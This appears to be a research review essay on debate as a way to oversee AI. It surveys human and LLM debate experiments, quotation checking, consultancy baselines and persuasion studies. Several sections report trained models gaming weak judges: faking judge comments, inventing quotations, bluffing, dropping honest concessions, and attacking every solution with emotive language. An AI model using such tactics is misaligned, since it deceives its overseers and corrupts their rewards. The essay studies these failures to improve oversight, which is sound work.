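The study shows at most that some models had a small advantage when they argued sincerely. Nobody had trained them to win these debates, so the study can't show whether the advantage would survive such training, which is predicted to remove it. It also can't show whether the advantage brought the judge closer to the truth, because the questions have no right answers.

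Human debaters can also give themselves away by their timing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al.) reports that the dishonest debater often took longer to write. The experimenters held back each pair of speeches until both were ready, so that the judge couldn't use the delay as a clue.

### What verified quotations did

Michael and colleagues had debaters answer questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so a debater could pick a misleading passage but couldn't pass off an invented one as genuine.

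The team compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

Consultants quoted more new text per round than debaters did (402 characters against 362), so the amount of quotation doesn't explain this difference. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to quote heavily because the judge has little reason to believe anything unquoted. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even without a supporting quotation.

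So judges gave weight to some unsupported claims, and they had good reason to. The opponent had the whole story and could have quoted any passage that contradicted a false claim. That risk discouraged lying even though judges saw, on average, only 3.5% of the story. A debater who disputes an intuitive claim has no such text to quote.

The team also examined the roughly 24 wrong verdicts in the debates. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited the judge's own false intuition, and in 13% the judge had relied on superficial behaviour. These figures are rough, because a verdict could have several causes and 29% of 24 is only seven debates. Still, they suggest that people sometimes rely on intuition or superficial impressions even when they can ask for a quotation.

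When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and often repeated quotations it had already used. But it was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant did so, and 74% when it argued for the right one. The lack of evidence may therefore be only part of the reason debate lost its advantage.

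*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported stronger results with AI debaters, again using judges who hadn't read the text. As debaters got better at winning, judges got better at finding the truth, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. However, Khan and colleagues' AI judge agreed with the most persuasive consultants more than 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might have with a more sceptical judge.

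Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a more sceptical judge and then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates before it. They also ran two new kinds of consultancy to find out which part of a debate helps the judge:

| Format | What the judge gets | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
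| Ensembled consultancy | Both sides' cases, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases side by side, with replies | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate therefore came from formats in which neither side had read the other's case. One-round debates, which allowed no reply, also helped the judge as much as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the judge benefited from comparing the evidence for each side and found little sign that refutation mattered.

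During training, the debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge quoted less, and the judge became no more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues add that if an easy tactic, such as repetition or a baseless claim, persuades equally well whether the claim is true or false, rewarding it shouldn't make the judge more accurate. Such a tactic has a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms used earlier. In their experiment, training could instead reward the use of better passages, which usually supported the right answer.

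### Debates with nothing to quote

If quotations account for much of the benefit, debate should help less when there is no hidden text to quote. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier Google DeepMind study, tested this on a wider range of tasks. According to Arnesen and colleagues, it found results like Khan's for reading comprehension but couldn't reproduce them on other tasks. These included GPQA and MMLU, two sets of exam questions on science and other subjects, which the debaters answered from what they already knew. Debates on these questions are closer to contests of intuitive claims, because a debater who remembers a fact often can't prove it to the judge.

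This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Michael says in his talk that the models of the time weren't very good at debating or judging, which could also have produced a null result. More recent models do sometimes benefit from debate when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports such gains on coding and logic problems, but only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds that the judge must also be above a certain level of ability.

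Elasky and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the critic's opening stance, and that rebuttals didn't affect the quality of the verdicts. The judge may therefore have gained largely by learning which side a more capable model had taken. Bare assertions also had some value in the earlier example, where the model, like these critics, hadn't been trained to win debates.

### Critics that learn to bluff

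*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens after such training. The team trained a model on competition mathematics. One copy, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, wrote a short critique. A less capable model judged the exchange, voting eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The team knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

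In a version without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. She adopted an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included these fake comments. The judge accepted claims that she hadn't justified, and its written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Her accuracy reached 72.6% and then fell.

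With Bob in the game, it reached 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training directly on the right answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Bob did well by pointing out steps Alice had skipped and claims she hadn't justified. The strict rule for intuitive claims is meant to work this way, and it suits mathematics, where an honest Alice can usually write out the missing step.

Bob became less honest, though. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. Kenton and colleagues had instructed some versions of Bob to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against Alice, but after training both behaved the same way. A judge could presumably have learned something from Bob's early concessions, and rewarding him for winning removed them. This supports the prediction that training removes outward signs of honesty,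 although the team didn't measure how informative the concessions were.

The judge coped because it could work through much of the mathematics itself. When Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning in private and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, Bob began bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, using capital letters and bold type. The judge could have checked the quotations against Alice's solution, which it had, but Bob still swayed it easily. In the reading-comprehension debates, software checked every quotation, so the judge didn't have to.

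With the weakened judge, adding a third turn, in which Alice could reply to Bob, raised her accuracy almost to the level she had reached in two-turn debates with the normal judge. She could answer a made-up quotation by pointing to what she had written, but if Bob had simply claimed to know that her answer was wrong, she could only have denied it.

Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of Bob's critiques. Without a limit, he wrote so much that he won almost every debate. They think debaters will learn to fool the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words gave good results, but left Bob too little room to explain subtle errors. A word limit also doesn't prevent intuitive claims, because they take only a few words to make.

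Another experiment comes closest to the honest side's problem with intuition. The team rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could know more than he could get the judge to accept. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its votes were too noisy to learn from. If better judges don't remove this gap, debate will lose some completeness even on questions that have proofs.

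### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems. Wells and colleagues' judge got worse during training, although the solutions kept improving. The critic learned to attack every solution as incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotive language, and the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. When the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

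A judge can give useful rewards while getting many verdicts wrong. Suppose it accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 1% of incorrect ones. If half the solutions are correct, its verdicts are right 54.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. But it accepts correct solutions ten times as often as incorrect ones, so training still favours correct solutions.

Google DeepMind's own summary, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, uses similar reasoning. After training, users receive only Alice's first answer, so Bob's conduct mostly doesn't matter as long as it improves that answer. This defence is reasonable for mathematics, but on questions where the judge can't tell true intuitive claims from false ones, both kinds win equally often, so Alice gains nothing by being right.

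The results of Wells and colleagues have other limits. Their model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experiment restricted how long it could reason. Wells and colleagues also showed only one run for each set of rules, so chance may account for some of the differences between the sets.

The critic may not need to train at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques for each problem and favouring those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, favouring the solutions the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but favouring the most damaging critiques had no measurable effect on accuracy compared with using ordinary ones.

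Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary tests, in which critics that didn't train alongside Alice helped no more than having no critic. Neither finding is firm. Arcadia Alignment's main experiment covered only 28 problems, and its method can't reproduce tactics that a model would discover only over a long training run. Whether an untrained critic is good enough matters for intuitive claims because it may still concede when it finds nothing wrong. If it is good enough, supervisors could keep those concessions informative by never rewarding the critic for winning.

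### How people respond to a flood of claims

All the judges in these training experiments were language models. People may be harder to fool in some ways, but a large study of persuasion suggests that they are bad at noticing false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

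The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight hours of paid time preparing. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, they raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters on the systems' methods didn't close the gap, which closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters.

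The number of claims seems to have mattered most. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, while restricted ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were hardly any more likely to feel lied to when a larger share of a persuader's claims were false (correlation 0.05).

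Confident wording didn't explain the AI systems' advantage. They used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and also fewer hedges. So a judge who distrusts an emphatic tone could still be misled by a calm list of false claims.

A fact-checker could test the claims in these conversations, so they weren't strictly intuitive claims. But to someone in a conversation that lasted about 14 minutes, many of them were in practice unsupported assertions. The study also differs from debate in that no opponent was present to challenge false claims, and the topics were political opinions with no right answer. It therefore can't show how often debate would mislead people. It does suggest that human judges can't be relied on to filter out false claims without an opponent who can refute them.

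### A test in which the honest side has only taste

No experiment described here tests a true intuition against a false one when neither side has evidence but the researchers know which is right. The moral dilemmas had no right answers, and the stories could be quoted as evidence. The mathematics and coding solutions and the 2020 physics debates had steps to inspect. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* reports what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, but it too used tasks with verifiable answers.

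Researchers often use such tasks because they need to know which debater was right. A question with a known answer usually has evidence that the honest debater can cite. To study intuition, experimenters have to know the answer but keep the decisive evidence out of the debate.

Jacob Pfau's "proof advice" questions, which came up in the discussion of prover-estimator debate, ask about a textbook proof that only the debaters can see. Suppose the question is whether a complex analysis textbook uses Liouville's theorem to prove that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root, and the correct answer is yes. The dishonest debater presents a different proof, which counts how many times a curve winds around a point. That proof is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue from taste that Liouville's theorem is the more natural choice for such a textbook.

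Pfau meant these questions as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. A good researcher often gives such advice from experience and can't fully explain it. Pfau wanted to know how often debaters can support their answers with arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes.

The design has a weakness as a test of intuition: the debaters have seen the proof, so the honest one conceals what it knows and argues from taste instead. Experimenters could also run a version in which the debaters haven't seen the proof, and each first predicts privately which one the book uses. The honest debater would then defend its real hunch, and experimenters could measure how often true and false hunches win. They should do this before and after training the debaters to win, since a difference that appears only before training would be of little use. A third group of debates, in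 which debaters may state their view but not argue for it, would show whether the arguments from taste affect who wins.

Researchers disagree about how far the existing results are likely to carry over to such questions. Pfau expects language models to keep generalising usefully from tasks with checkable answers to looser ones, and thinks the practical value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to make that generalisation more reliable. Kenton and colleagues are more cautious, warning that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

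### Fewer and longer debates

Beth Barnes argued in the same discussion that researchers should set a higher standard for success. She would like them to test whether well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. This takes many debates, so each one has to use few resources and be shallow.

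A rough calculation supports her point. Researchers would need about 900 debates and 900 consultancies to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. By contrast, 59 consecutive debates without a wrong verdict would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that judges err less than 5% of the time. With so few debates, judges could spend days on each.

The human debates at New York University passed the easier test but would fail this one. Judges were wrong in 16% of them, and even when they reported at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time. Because some of the questions were faulty, Michael and colleagues estimate that nobody could have scored much above 92.5%.

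Geoffrey Irving agreed with Barnes about the standard and said it was one way her experiments differed from some later ones. Michael thinks debate will need a great deal of human feedback to become competitive, an amount comparable to what AI companies already use to train models with human ratings.

Barnes's standard would need some adjustment for proof-advice questions. A judge who can't see the textbook can rely only on the debaters' arguments from taste, and even an excellent mathematician would sometimes guess wrongly which proof the book uses. Researchers could first measure how often such experts guess correctly without a debate, then test whether a debate brings a layperson up to that level.
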